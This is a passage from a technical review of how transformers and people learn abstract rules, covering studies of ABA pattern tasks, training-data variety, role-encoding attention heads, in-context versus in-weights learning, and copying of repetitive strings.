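with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−cn). Here f*(z) is the correct label, and C and c are constants that depend on the task and the model. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability, in any template, that a given symbol fills one of the placeholders. If 100 symbols are equally likely in the same-or-different task, each appears in 2% of the αβ strings, so ρ = 50. Using 400 symbols raises ρ to 200 and halves the second term. More examples made from the same 100 symbols reduce only the first term, so repetition cannot replace variety.

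The bound does not require each symbol to appear in every role, which is consistent with Li and Webb's large-vocabulary networks succeeding after the role swap.

The proof covers an idealised transformer with one layer, unlimited width and random weights that stay fixed except in the final layer. It also assumes a cosine activation function, which made the mathematics easier, and that no string matches more than one template. The experiments suggest that the constants in the proof are large, since even on the two-template program task, a transformer needed a surprisingly large number of examples before it handled new variable names well. Marcus's criticism therefore does not hold for transformers in general, but they may need far more examples than such a simple rule would suggest.

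Boix-Adserà and colleagues reduced this need by adding one number, a, to each attention head. A head normally scores two positions through a product of trained weight tables, W_K W_Qᵀ. The modified head uses

W_K W_Qᵀ + aI

where I is the identity matrix. The extra part adds a times the dot product of the two positions' vectors, which is large when both hold the same symbol. On several template tasks, this cut the data needed by about a factor of ten. As with the shared filter, all symbols train the same number, but here the designer has also pointed the network towards identity.

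Pretraining may produce something similar without the designer's help. The language model GPT-2 learned to tell αβα from αββ better when the researchers started from its pretrained weights than from random ones. Some of its attention heads already had unusually large values along the diagonal of W_K W_Qᵀ, much as if pretraining had added aI. The researchers suggest that these heads may explain the advantage, but they did not test this by removing the heads.

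### Producing a symbol never seen in training

To classify "wo fe wo" as ABA, a network only has to output one of two labels, both of which occur in training. To complete "wo fe" by the same rule, it must output "wo", a symbol that was never the correct answer in training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which the network must repeat a single symbol. It is trained to output A for A and B for B, then tested on D.

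With only one symbol in the input, attention has no choice about where to look, and each head just multiplies the symbol's embedding by a table of weights. If M is the sum of these tables, the score of symbol j for the input i is

score(j | i) = e_i · M e_j

Training on A, B and C mostly strengthens the parts of M that connect each of these symbols with itself. A simplified version, which leaves out the pushes against wrong answers, is

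M ≈ k (e_A e_Aᵀ + e_B e_Bᵀ + e_C e_Cᵀ)

where k is the amount learned and each embedding has length 1. The score of A for the input A is then about k. The score of D for the input D is

k [(e_A · e_D)² + (e_B · e_D)² + (e_C · e_D)²]

Two random vectors with d entries are nearly at right angles when d is large, and each squared product averages 1/d. The expected score for D is therefore 3k/d. With d = 300, D gets about 1% of the strength that A gets. A larger embedding makes it easier to tell symbols apart but harder to transfer what the network has learned about one symbol to another.

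The published theorem describes the start of training. As the embedding size increases, the rate at which the loss on an unseen symbol falls approaches zero, provided the learning rate keeps the fall in training loss within a fixed limit. In the experiments, copying got worse in models with larger embeddings, but the theorem does not prove that longer training must fail.

Another number per head solves the problem. Boix-Adserà and colleagues replaced the weight tables that make up M, W_V W_Oᵀ, with

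W_V W_Oᵀ + bI

In the simplified calculation, this adds b to the score of every symbol for itself. Correct answers on A, B and C all increase b, so D's score for itself rises too. The researchers proved that the loss on unseen symbols then starts to fall at a rate that does not vanish as the embedding grows.

They also trained GPT-2 from scratch on Wikipedia text with both numbers in every head, which added 288 parameters to its 117 million. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small collection and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. The change did not harm ordinary prediction, but these small gains do not show that the model became better at using rules.

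### Invented languages

Large language models have already processed almost every token that a test can use, so it is hard to give them a new symbol. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, instead gave models written rules for invented languages in which familiar patterns lead to wrong answers, with no example outputs. They collected 50 answers per rule from GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning. They were arguing against the claim that surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, can explain everything language models do.

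One experiment tested whether models simply repeat unusual material from the prompt. The researchers asked for an ordinary English story, either with or without a list of rare letter pairs in the prompt. In a third condition, they described the same letter pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The table shows the rare pairs as a median share of all letter pairs in the stories, after the researchers had removed other text:

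| Model | English story, no list | English story, list in prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

Including the list in the prompt had a small effect, and telling the models to use it had a large one. Llama, the only model without instruction training, was an exception. Its use of the rare pairs did not differ reliably between the new-language condition and the condition where the prompt included the list without the instruction (p = 0.23).

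A translation task came closer to a crossed test. In one invented language, the endings -qw, -jx and -kz marked past, present and future. In the other, -jx marked the past, -kz the present and -qw the future. A model that copied the ending would always give the wrong tense. The task combined about 15 such requirements, and every model came closer to the correct translation than random strings did. That is an easy standard to meet, because a model can beat random strings by getting a few pieces right.

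The models did much worse on a harder translation that used mainly digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. Median similarity scores, where 1 is a perfect match, were 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen with reasoning sometimes matched the answer key exactly in the translation tasks. Zimmerman and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' dependence on familiar forms, but the harder task also had more requirements, so the unfamiliar symbols may not be the only cause. The leading systems of 2026 are newer than these models and might do better.

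These results are good evidence that some models can follow a stated rule when familiar patterns favour another answer, but much weaker evidence about how models handle symbols with no prior associations. The digit 2 has a well-trained embedding and strong associations with quantity, and even a rare pair such as "qw" consists of letters that the model has processed many times. The tasks test whether a model can override what it has learned about a symbol, whereas "wo fe wo" tests whether a learner can apply a rule to a symbol it has learned nothing about. The models were also given the rules in English, whereas the infants had to work them out from examples. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest testing a lexinvariant model, a language model that has no fixed embeddings for its symbols and so would have to rely on how they are used in the text it is given.

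## How variety in the training data decides the outcome

In *Variability and detection of invariant structure* (2002), the psychologist Rebecca Gómez presented evidence that people learn a link between two words more easily when the word between them varies more. She played adults and 18-month-old infants strings of three invented words, such as "pel kicey jic". The first word determined the third, a pattern written as aXb, and the middle word came from a pool whose size differed between groups. Gómez used two languages with the same pairs of neighbouring words, so listeners could tell the languages apart only by the link between a and b.

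In the experiment with adults, the pool contained 2, 6, 12 or 24 middle words. Adults did poorly with the small pools and well with the pool of 24. Both infants and adults learned the link between the first and last words only when neighbouring words predicted each other least.

### Repetition, entropy and the cost of a list

Onnis, Christiansen and colleagues (2003), in *Reduction of Uncertainty in Human Sequential Learning*, repeated the experiment with 60 students and added a pool of one word. Each language had three first words, each with its own last word. Every student heard 432 strings in about 18 minutes and then judged whether 12 strings followed the rules. Each pair of first and last words occurred 144 times whatever the size of the pool, but other properties of the input changed with it. One is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which equals log₂ n bits for n equally likely words:

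| Words in the pool (n) | Entropy of the middle word | Different strings (3n) | Times each string occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 3 | 144 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 6 | 72 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 18 | 24 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 36 | 12 |
| 24 | 4.6 | 72 | 6 |

Accuracy followed a U shape. It was close to 100% with one middle word, significantly lower with two, and high again with 24. But each group had only 12 students, and when another 60 read the strings on a screen, the number of middle words had no reliable effect.

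Onnis and colleagues suggest that people attend to whatever reduces their uncertainty most. With one middle word, neighbouring words give no new information, and with 24 they are too unpredictable to be useful. With a number in between, they seem reliable enough to distract people from the link between a and b.

This account is informal, and a short calculation shows it is incomplete. Every first word a occurred equally often with each of the n middle words in the pool, so P(X | a) = P(X) = 1/n. The first word therefore never reduced uncertainty about the middle word, but it always removed log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of uncertainty about the last word. A learner who tracked only statistical dependence would have found the link between first and last words in every group. Pool size did change how often each pair of neighbours occurred, from 72 times with a pool of two to 6 times with a pool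 of 24.

How much a learner has to memorise may also matter. A learner can store either 3n whole strings, or three a–b pairs and a list of n middle words. For n = 24 that means 72 items or 27, but for n = 1 it means 3 or 4. The correct test strings had all occurred in training, so memorising whole strings was enough to pass the test. This could explain the high accuracy with one middle word. But Onnis and colleagues point out that six strings repeated 72 times should also be easy to memorise, and people did worse on those.

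Computer models have reproduced the benefit of a larger pool. Fitz (2011), in *A liquid-state model of variability effects in learning nonadjacent dependencies*, obtained a similar effect with a recurrent network that has fixed random internal connections and learns only its output weights. Yang (2017), in *One Model for the Learning of Language*, used a program that searches for short rules to generate the strings it receives. The program tended to list the strings when the pool was small, and gave more probability to rules containing the a–b links as the pool grew from 2 to 25. Yang's draft describes an ideal learner rather than a neural network, but it shows how variety can favour a rule simply by making the list of strings longer.

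### Four kinds of variety in the ABA task

Li and Webb ran the most direct test of this idea in neural networks, in which networks complete a pattern after one example of ABA or ABB. They trained transformers from random weights, using the design of the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers and about 86 million parameters).

Their main measure was the flip rate, the share of prompts on which swapping the averaged hidden states for the two rules makes the network follow the other rule. They varied the training data in four ways:

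| What varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 or more |
| Role-token bias | near 0% at 100% bias | 98% at 0% bias |
| Number of symbols | 0% with 50, 5% with 100 | close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of rules (100 symbols) | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |

Role-token bias is the share of symbols that appear in only one role during training. Comparing levels of this bias is the most informative of the four comparisons, because in-distribution accuracy stayed near the maximum at every level.

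The number of prompts is less informative, since networks trained on only 200 prompts did not generalise at all. The comparison between two and ten rules changed the length of the patterns as well as the number of rules. The two rules were the usual patterns of three symbols, while the ten were patterns of five, such as ABCBA.

Repetition may explain why the jump comes between 100 and 500 symbols, though Li and Webb did not test this. With 100 symbols, the two rules have 100 × 99 × 2 = 19,800 possible examples, so each appeared about 100 times in the two million training prompts. With 500 symbols, each appeared about four times, and with 10,000, most never appeared. A network trained on 100 symbols could therefore store a list of which examples follow which rule. The list would also work on new in-distribution prompts, because the same examples recur there with different symbols to complete.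 With ten rules, the list would be longer. If the rules are equally common, examples with two different symbols appear about 20 times each, and most of those with three never appear.

### When answers and flip rate disagree

The reversed-role test swaps the lists of A and B symbols. Networks with 100 symbols did worse on this test as bias rose, while those with a much larger vocabulary did well at every level of bias.

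The length of the list is again a plausible reason. To use the shortcut, a network must learn separately whether each symbol is an A or a B. The bias experiments used five million training prompts, so with 100 symbols, each appeared third about 50,000 times. With 10,000 symbols, that falls to about 500. By contrast, comparing the third symbol with the first two is a single operation that improves with practice on any symbol.

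The reversed-role test and the flip rate do not always give the same result. Li and Webb do not state what vocabulary size they used when they found the fall from 98% to near 0. Their bias experiments used between 100 and 20,000 symbols, and their plots of the bias results over training use 100. If the 98% also comes from 100 symbols, it is hard to reconcile with the 5% they report for the same unbiased task, unless they measured the 98% later in training. If it comes from a much larger vocabulary, then at 100% bias the networks passed the reversed-role test with a flip rate near zero. In that case, a low flip rate does not show that a network lacks the rule, and the network's answers on the reversed-role test are better evidence.

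Li and Webb measured flip rates when accuracy first reached 95%. The rates were low for small vocabularies, but with 50 or 100 symbols they rose sharply if training continued long after that point. These networks had first solved the task in some other way and only later came to represent roles separately from symbols.

A smaller network did not go through this stage. With 50 symbols, a transformer with two layers and about half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy reached the threshold. The 12-layer network had a flip rate of 0% at that point, and its flip rate took about 6.5 times as many training steps to rise. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the first solution. The small network needed more steps than the large one to solve the task.

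### How much the design of the network matters

Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer that might help it represent roles. They gave each position its own weights in the feed-forward steps, used the same weights for all three parts of attention, or replaced the dot product in attention with a small trained network. With 10,000 symbols, flip rates were 100% for the first two changes and about 90% for the third.

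They also trained a multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and received the embeddings of all the symbols at once. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, and bias and vocabulary size affected it much as they affected the transformer. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its highest accuracy, while the transformer needed 20,000.

This result is consistent with Boix-Adserà and colleagues' proof that ordinary fully connected networks cannot apply repetition rules to unseen symbols, because every symbol in Li and Webb's tests had appeared in training, though in other combinations. Their perceptron also used the same embedding for a symbol at every position, unlike the networks in Tupper and Shahriari's experiments.

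Variety had a similar effect on a task with a different structure. The network read two pairs of arbitrary symbols, arranged like "Alice friendly, Bob tall", followed by one of the names, and had to give the attribute that went with it. Li and Webb again swapped averaged hidden states, this time to make the network answer with the attribute from the other pair. The swap succeeded on every prompt when any symbol could fill either place in a pair, but on 44% when each symbol was always a name or always an attribute.

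### Attention heads that represent roles

Li and Webb based their work on a mechanism that *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* identified in pretrained models. Suppose the prompt gives the examples "dog cat dog" and "sun map sun", followed by "pen cup". The model reaches the answer "pen" in three steps:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each example with the words before it. They pass on the position of the match and not the word itself, so "dog" and "sun" receive the same code, for role A.
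2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt read the codes at the ends of the two examples and predict that the next word has role A.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word with role A in the unfinished example and copy it.

An ordinary induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. It would not help here because "cup" has not occurred before.

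To locate these heads, the researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts such as "dog cat dog" and "cat dog dog". Both end in "dog", but its role is different. They copied internal values from one run into the other and calculated

s = [f*(y*) − f*(y)] − [f(y*) − f(y)]

y is the original correct answer, and y* is the answer that the copied values should produce. The function f gives the model's scores before the change, and f* gives them after it. Suppose y scored 5 and y* scored 2 before the change, and y scored 3 and y* scored 4 after it. The score of y* minus the score of y rose from −3 to 1, so s = 4. A positive s means that the copied part of the model carries information about the role and affects the answer.

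In Llama 3.1 70B, copying values that encode the role had an effect in early layers, mainly at the third word of each example, and in middle layers, at the end of the prompt. When the two prompts followed the same rule but swapped the words in the unfinished example, the effect appeared in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. In a separate analysis of a Llama 3 model, the same researchers found that the symbol abstraction heads produced similar outputs when the role was the same, even if the words differed.

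The evidence covered 13 models from four families and included analogies between letter strings and between words. It was consistent for Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 but ambiguous for GPT-2. Because the researchers studied models that were already trained, they could not determine which properties of the training text produced the heads.

Li and Webb could control those properties, but their networks only partly reproduced the mechanism. Three heads in the first layer acted as symbol abstraction heads, but the networks had no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, they kept the two new symbols in separate parts of the final hidden state and gradually rotated that state until the correct symbol was in the part that determines the output. Li and Webb suspect that networks need to train on a greater variety of rules to develop the missing heads. The perceptron had no attention heads,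 so attention cannot be the only way to represent a role, but how the perceptron represents one is unknown.

### Variety and repetition in people and transformers

A network uses in-context learning when it completes "pen cup" by comparing it with the examples and working out the rule from the present input. With in-weights learning, it answers from associations stored in its parameters during training. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) compared how people (n = 530) and transformers divide their learning between the two.

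On each trial, participants saw a picture surrounded by a ring of seven pictures and seven digits. One picture in the ring matched the one in the centre, and the correct digit was always three places clockwise from it. Nobody told participants this rule. They could work it out from feedback or memorise which digit went with each picture.

The researchers varied how often each picture appeared in the centre. If r is a picture's rank from most to least common, its probability was

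p(r) ∝ 1 / r^α

All pictures were equally common at α = 0, while at α = 4 the most common one appeared in 92% of trials. Four groups of 30 people trained with α = 0, 1, 2 or 4, then took two tests. One test used new pictures and required the rule. The other had a familiar picture in the centre and new ones in the ring, and required memory. Guessing gives about 10% accuracy.

| Learner and training | New pictures (rule) | New ring (memory) |
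|---|---|---|
| People, α = 0 | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| People, α = 4 | 17.0% | 97.4% |
| Transformers, α = 0 | about 100% | about 10% |
| Transformers, α = 4 | about 10% | about 100% |

Both kinds of learner changed strategy at about α = 1. The variety of the pictures did not affect people's accuracy at the end of training, so again their strategy could not be identified from their training results. In a further test, as in a crossed test, the rule gave a different digit from the one paired with the picture in training. Learners trained with α = 0 mostly followed the rule, and those trained on repetitive data mostly followed memory. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a new sample of people.

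Few learners acquired both strategies from these data. Only 5 of 127 people did well on both tests. When the distributions were mixed, so that half of the trials used equally common pictures and the other half used α = 2, 17 of 50 people and 31 of 50 transformers did well on both. A learner can therefore remember particular answers and still learn the rule if the training data contain enough repetition to support memorisation and enough variety to support learning the rule.

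The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who trained on the varied trials first did better with new pictures than those who trained on the repetitive trials first, and the two groups remembered familiar pictures equally well. Transformers did not benefit from either order. They lost the strategy they had learned in the first half of training during the second half, when the data favoured the other strategy. The evidence about people comes from one comparison between two groups of 50, and none of the other orders the researchers tried made a reliable difference.

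People and the transformer also seem to apply the rule in similar steps. In the transformer, one attention head copies information about each picture to the digit three places further on, and another finds the digit that carries information about the central picture. To observe people's steps, the researchers blurred the display so that participants had to move a small clear window over it. On trials with new pictures, people trained with α = 0 uncovered the matching picture 84.5% of the time and the correct digit 82.8% of the time. For people trained with α = 2, the figures were 43.0% and 32.6%. People linked only the matching picture to its digit, whereas the transformer linked every picture in the ring to a digit.

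Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also trained feed-forward and recurrent networks, and neither learned to apply the rule to new pictures. This limits Li and Webb's conclusion that the design of the network is unimportant. Both kinds can learn in context under other conditions, as Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield acknowledge, but transformers seem to do so under a wider range of conditions.

### Why a general solution can appear and then disappear

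Variety can also mean the number of different tasks in the training data. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of D tasks and tested them on new tasks. In one version, each task was an urn with its own mixture of coloured balls, and the network had to predict the colour of the next ball from those already drawn.

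A memorising predictor infers which of the D training urns the balls are coming from and uses that urn's mixture. A generalising predictor estimates the mixture from the balls drawn so far. Suppose there are two training urns, one 90% red and one 10% red. After one red ball from a training urn, the memorising predictor gives the next ball an 82% chance of being red, which is correct for these data. The generalising predictor gives 67%, because it treats every mixture as equally likely before the first draw. If the balls instead come from a new urn that is 60% red, and 60 of the first 100 are red, the memorising predictor assigns almost all the probability to the 90% urn and gives red a 90% chance, while the generalising predictor gives 59.8%.

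Memorising therefore does better in training and worse on new tasks. Even so, for middling values of D the transformers first behaved like the generalising predictor and only later like the memorising one. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a balance between accuracy and simplicity. In slightly simplified notation, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

η = γ N^(1 − a) ΔL − ΔK

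N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is. ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity, which grows with D because it has to store every task. The constants γ and a describe how fast evidence from the data accumulates. Early in training N is small, so the penalty dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the advantage in loss outweighs the penalty. The change comes at

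N* = (ΔK / (γ ΔL))^(1 / (1 − a))

If a = 0.5, for example, doubling ΔK makes the general solution last four times as long. More tasks also bring the two predictors closer together, which reduces ΔL and delays the change further.

With three fitted constants, this model closely predicted the transformers' outputs in three kinds of task, and the probability it assigned to memorising had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the measured behaviour. It also fits the finding that wider networks memorise more, a finding that agrees with Li and Webb's comparison of a large and a small transformer. The model applies only to tasks where two predictors account for nearly everything the network does, and Wurgaft and colleagues did not extend it to predictions on new tasks.

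Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined what happens inside the network. They trained small transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which each state depends only on the one before it. All the networks began by predicting from how often each state had occurred. What they did next depended on K:

| Number of chains | Course of training |
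|---|---|
| below about 94 | memorises the chains |
| about 94 to about 7,000 | learns to estimate any chain from the sequence, then memorises |
| above about 7,000 | expected to keep the general method |

The lower threshold comes from competition between a group of components that memorises and a group that estimates. Whichever group predicts better early in training gains more influence over the output and receives larger updates, so the other stops improving. This resembles gradient starvation. At K = 94, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either learned the general method quickly or had not learned it after 50,000 steps.

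Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by slowing the updates to the general method and leaving everything else the same, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorising easier by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. Slowing a method's updates does not change its final accuracy or complexity, so the threshold must depend on the speed of learning as well as on the balance that Wurgaft and colleagues describe.

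The upper threshold is less certain. Gibson and colleagues inferred it from how long the general method lasted, which grew in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)². By this formula, the method lasts 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500. But they could not be sure that any network would never memorise, because the training loss kept falling slowly and might eventually have dropped below the lowest loss the general method can reach.

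Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies changed in the opposite direction, from another solution to one that represents roles. The formula for η suggests why longer training would not reverse this change. In the urn task, the general method predicts less accurately than memorising during training because it does not use the mixtures of the training urns. But the rule in the ABA task gives the right answer to every training prompt, so memorising cannot lower the loss. With ΔL = 0, only the complexity penalty remains, so longer training never favours memorising.

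## Copying and step-by-step reasoning that depend on nearby text

Copying is one of the simplest rules a language model can follow, where item k of the output is item k of the input, whatever the items are. But a model can copy most strings perfectly without this rule by using the text around each item to find its place in the input. This method fails when the same text occurs more than once.

### Two ways to copy a string

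*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two copying algorithms. The position-based algorithm keeps track of the current position, k, and copies the k-th item of the input. The context-based algorithm finds the last few items of its output in the input and copies whatever follows them. An induction head does this by matching a single item.

Suppose the input is p m k n m k q and the model chooses each next item by finding the last two items it wrote in the input. After it writes "p m k", it looks for "m k", which occurs twice, followed by n the first time and q the second. If the model always uses the first occurrence, it writes n, then "m k", then n again, and never reaches q. If it always uses the last occurrence, it writes p m k q and stops too soon. The position-based algorithm copies both n and q correctly because n is the fourth item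 and q is the seventh.

Matching three items would solve this example, since "p m k" and "n m k" each occur only once. But longer matches also fail when the repeated sequence is long enough, and in a string of identical letters the model can't use a match of any length to tell how much it has already copied.

In the position-based algorithm, the distance a model must look back depends on the length of the string. If the input has n items followed by b separators, the model must look back n + b − 1 places from the end of its text to find each item it copies. With three separators, that is 9 places for a string of seven items and 10 for a string of eight. An attention head that always looks back the same distance can therefore copy strings of only one length.

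Wen and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer whose position encoding depends only on distance can copy every string of zeros and ones up to length five. They also proved that two layers with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most current language models use, are enough to copy much longer strings. Large models have far more than two layers, so if they fail to copy by position, the likely reason is how they learn rather than what they can represent.

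### Tests of frontier models

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues asked five models to copy strings well within the length they can process: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. They used three kinds of repetitive input:

| Input | How the researchers made it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nested repetition | write a string, one random symbol, then the same string again, and repeat the process | 128 to 4,095 symbols |
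| Unequal frequencies | draw each letter at random, with 95% a and 5% b | 128 to 4,095 letters |
| Lists of measurements | repeat a cycle of 2 to 10 numbers | 200 to 500 numbers |

In the list task, the models had to rewrite the numbers as a Python list. Each model received 50 inputs for every list length and every range of string lengths. All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy fell on longer ones, often to well below 50%.

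A copy counted as correct only if every symbol was right, so the scores understate how accurately the models copied. A model that copies each symbol correctly with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others, would copy a string of 1,000 symbols perfectly 37% of the time and a string of 4,000 only 2% of the time. The fall in accuracy with length is therefore weak evidence that the models lack a general rule.

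In another test, Wen and colleagues kept the length at 1,000 letters and varied the amount of repetition. They repeated a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters, then flipped each letter (a to b, or b to a) with a probability between 2% and 30%. With four-letter blocks, 92% of the blocks stay unchanged at the lowest flip rate and 32% at a rate of 25%. For all three models in this test (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus), accuracy fell as more blocks stayed unchanged, at every block size.

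This is better evidence that repetition itself causes errors, but it could do so in two ways. A model might lose its place among identical blocks, or it might keep its place and "correct" a flipped letter to fit the pattern. Wen and colleagues set Gemini to a low level of step-by-step reasoning and turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen, so these models might copy better when they can reason at length. The tests do not cover models released since June.

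### A conjecture about the cause

Wen and colleagues conjecture that language models use a mixture of the two algorithms. The position-based part would then fail at unfamiliar lengths, and the context-based part would fail on repeated text. Their direct evidence comes from small transformers trained only to copy, not from the frontier models.

When trained on random strings with zeros and ones equally common, the small networks copied new strings of that kind perfectly but did poorly when one symbol was much more common. Training on strings with unequal frequencies mostly fixed this up to the trained length of 100, but none of the standard position encodings let the networks copy much longer strings. Experiments in 2024 had already found that transformers trained on short strings often failed on longer ones with repeated segments.

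Wen and colleagues also examined attention in one of these networks. In the first layer, some attention went to the markers around the input, which could help the network work out its position, and some followed the pattern expected of an induction head. In the last layer, on a string that the network copied incorrectly, attention went to both the correct item and wrong items at regular intervals nearby. This pattern fits a mixture of the two algorithms, but the researchers did not show that either algorithm caused the error.

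They then changed the position encoding to make copying by position easy. Their encoding, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row and a column and starts a new row at every line break. If the input and output are on separate lines, item k has nearly the same column in both, so the head can attend to a fixed column offset regardless of the string's length.

Wen and colleagues pretrained two language models with 1.4 billion parameters, one with ordinary RoPE and one with 2D-RoPE, then trained them further to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. Both copied nearly everything at that length. At 4,000 tokens, the RoPE model scored 0% and the 2D-RoPE model scored 92%. These figures are for strings with unequal symbol frequencies. For strings with nested repetition, two tables in the paper give conflicting results for the same models.

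The new encoding, 2D-RoPE, introduces a different dependence on context. It lost most of its advantage when the researchers replaced the line break with an asterisk, but a version that learns where rows begin still worked.

### Knowing when to stop

When a model copies a string of identical letters, the only difficult step is ending the copy at the right length, because every letter is the same. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, report that frontier models copy random letters almost perfectly but often fail to stop at the right length when the letters are identical. Asked to copy 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 models wrote too many in one case, stopped early in another, and returned nothing in a third.

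Guo and colleagues prove that some transformers cannot solve this task on long strings, however wide they are. In these transformers, the only information about position is a number added to each attention score, and this number stops changing beyond some distance. The transformers fail because attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens and rounds the total, which eventually stops changing when the contributions are identical. Similarly, a counter that keeps three significant digits counts correctly up to 1,000 but then stays there, because 1,001 rounds back to 1,000.

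For a network with D layers that calculates with p-bit numbers, this happens by the time the run of identical letters reaches

κ = Σ_ℓ (n_ℓ + 2ᵖ)

where the sum is over the layers and n_ℓ is the distance beyond which position no longer matters in layer ℓ. After κ letters, one more makes no difference to the scores for the next token. To copy L letters, the network must write another letter after L − 1 and stop after L. If L − 1 is at least κ, it has to do the same thing in both cases, so if it completes the copy it also continues past the end.

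This resembles what frontier models do when they write too much, but probably does not explain those failures. With 16-bit numbers, 2ᵖ is 65,536, so the proof guarantees failure only on runs far longer than 300 letters, although rounding may cause errors on shorter runs. The proof also does not cover models that use RoPE.

Guo and colleagues also constructed a two-layer transformer that uses the position-based algorithm to copy every string up to a chosen length and then stop, however repetitive the string is. The first layer computes each token's distance from the marker at the start of its string and stores the remainders when this distance is divided by several small primes. With the primes 5, 7, 11 and 13, the 100th item has the remainders 0, 2, 1 and 9, and the 101st has 1, 3, 2 and 10. After the 100th item is copied, the second layer finds the input position with the 101st item's remainders.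 The marker at the end of the input also has a position, so after the last letter the second layer finds that marker in the same way and the network stops.

These four remainders identify every position up to 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005, after which they repeat. Guo and colleagues trained a network with this encoding, and others with standard encodings, to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters. Four fifths of the training strings consisted of runs of repeated letters and another tenth of a single letter, so repetition was not new to the networks at test time. The table gives the share of strings copied perfectly near the maximum training length, averaged over three training runs:

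| Position encoding | Random letters | Runs of about 100 letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.049 |
| RoPE | 0.972 | 0.809 | 0.257 |
| ALiBi (a penalty that grows with distance) | 0.997 | 0.927 | 0.122 |
| Hard-ALiBi (some heads limited to nearby tokens) | 1.000 | 0.215 | 0.056 |
| Sinusoidal (absolute position) | 0.969 | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| Prime remainders | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

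The Hard-ALiBi network shows the dependence on context most clearly. It copied random letters perfectly but almost always failed when every letter was the same. The comparison with the last row is less exact because the networks differed in size and training budget, although the network with prime remainders was smaller, with two layers instead of six.

It also copied strings well beyond its training lengths, averaging at least 98% accuracy for each kind of string between 2,008 and 5,000 letters. Its accuracy on random strings was only 0.35% at 5,008 letters, just after the remainders begin to repeat. This sudden failure is good evidence that the network had learned to use the remainders rather than match nearby text.

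### Reasoning with the whole trace or one part of it

When reasoning step by step, a language model also reuses its own earlier text: it writes out intermediate steps before the answer, and every new token can depend on everything already written. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* compares this chain-of-thought reasoning with a recursive model, which solves each subproblem in a separate text and passes only the answer back.

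The expression add(square(double(2)), 1) can be calculated modulo 10, keeping only the last digit of each result. The steps are double(2) = 4, square(4) = 6 and add(6, 1) = 7. While the chain-of-thought model works out square(4), its input also contains the original expression and the calculation of double(2). The recursive model's input for this step contains only square(4) and the model's working for that step.

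The researchers trained both models on the same calculations, so the comparison concerns how much of the trace each model can use. A model with the whole trace can do everything the recursive model can, because it can learn to ignore the parts that the recursive model doesn't receive. Whether it learns this depends on which rule training selects.

### Why both models do well in distribution

The paper's argument uses description length, the number of bits needed to write down a predictor. Let ℓ(f) be this length for a predictor f. The lengths must satisfy

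Σ_f 2^(−ℓ(f)) ≤ 1

so at most 2ᵏ predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. There are few short predictors, and this is why a short one that fits the training data is likely to be right on similar data.

A predictor that is wrong on a share q of inputs answers n random training examples correctly with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). Adding up these small probabilities over all predictors, with more allowance for short ones, gives a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor that fits all n training examples satisfies

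error ≤ (ℓ(f) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

As an illustration, suppose a rule takes 1,000 bits to describe, there are 100,000 training examples, and δ is 0.05. The error on new examples from the same process is then at most 0.7%.

The researchers proved that, in an idealised form of transformer, a chain-of-thought model can pick out the current subproblem from the whole trace and apply the recursive model's rule to it. This requires a few more layers and multiplies the number of parameters by a constant. Tripling the description length raises the bound in the example from 0.7% to 2.1%, and more training data can lower it again. Access to the whole trace therefore does little harm in distribution.

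### Why the shortest rule can depend on irrelevant text

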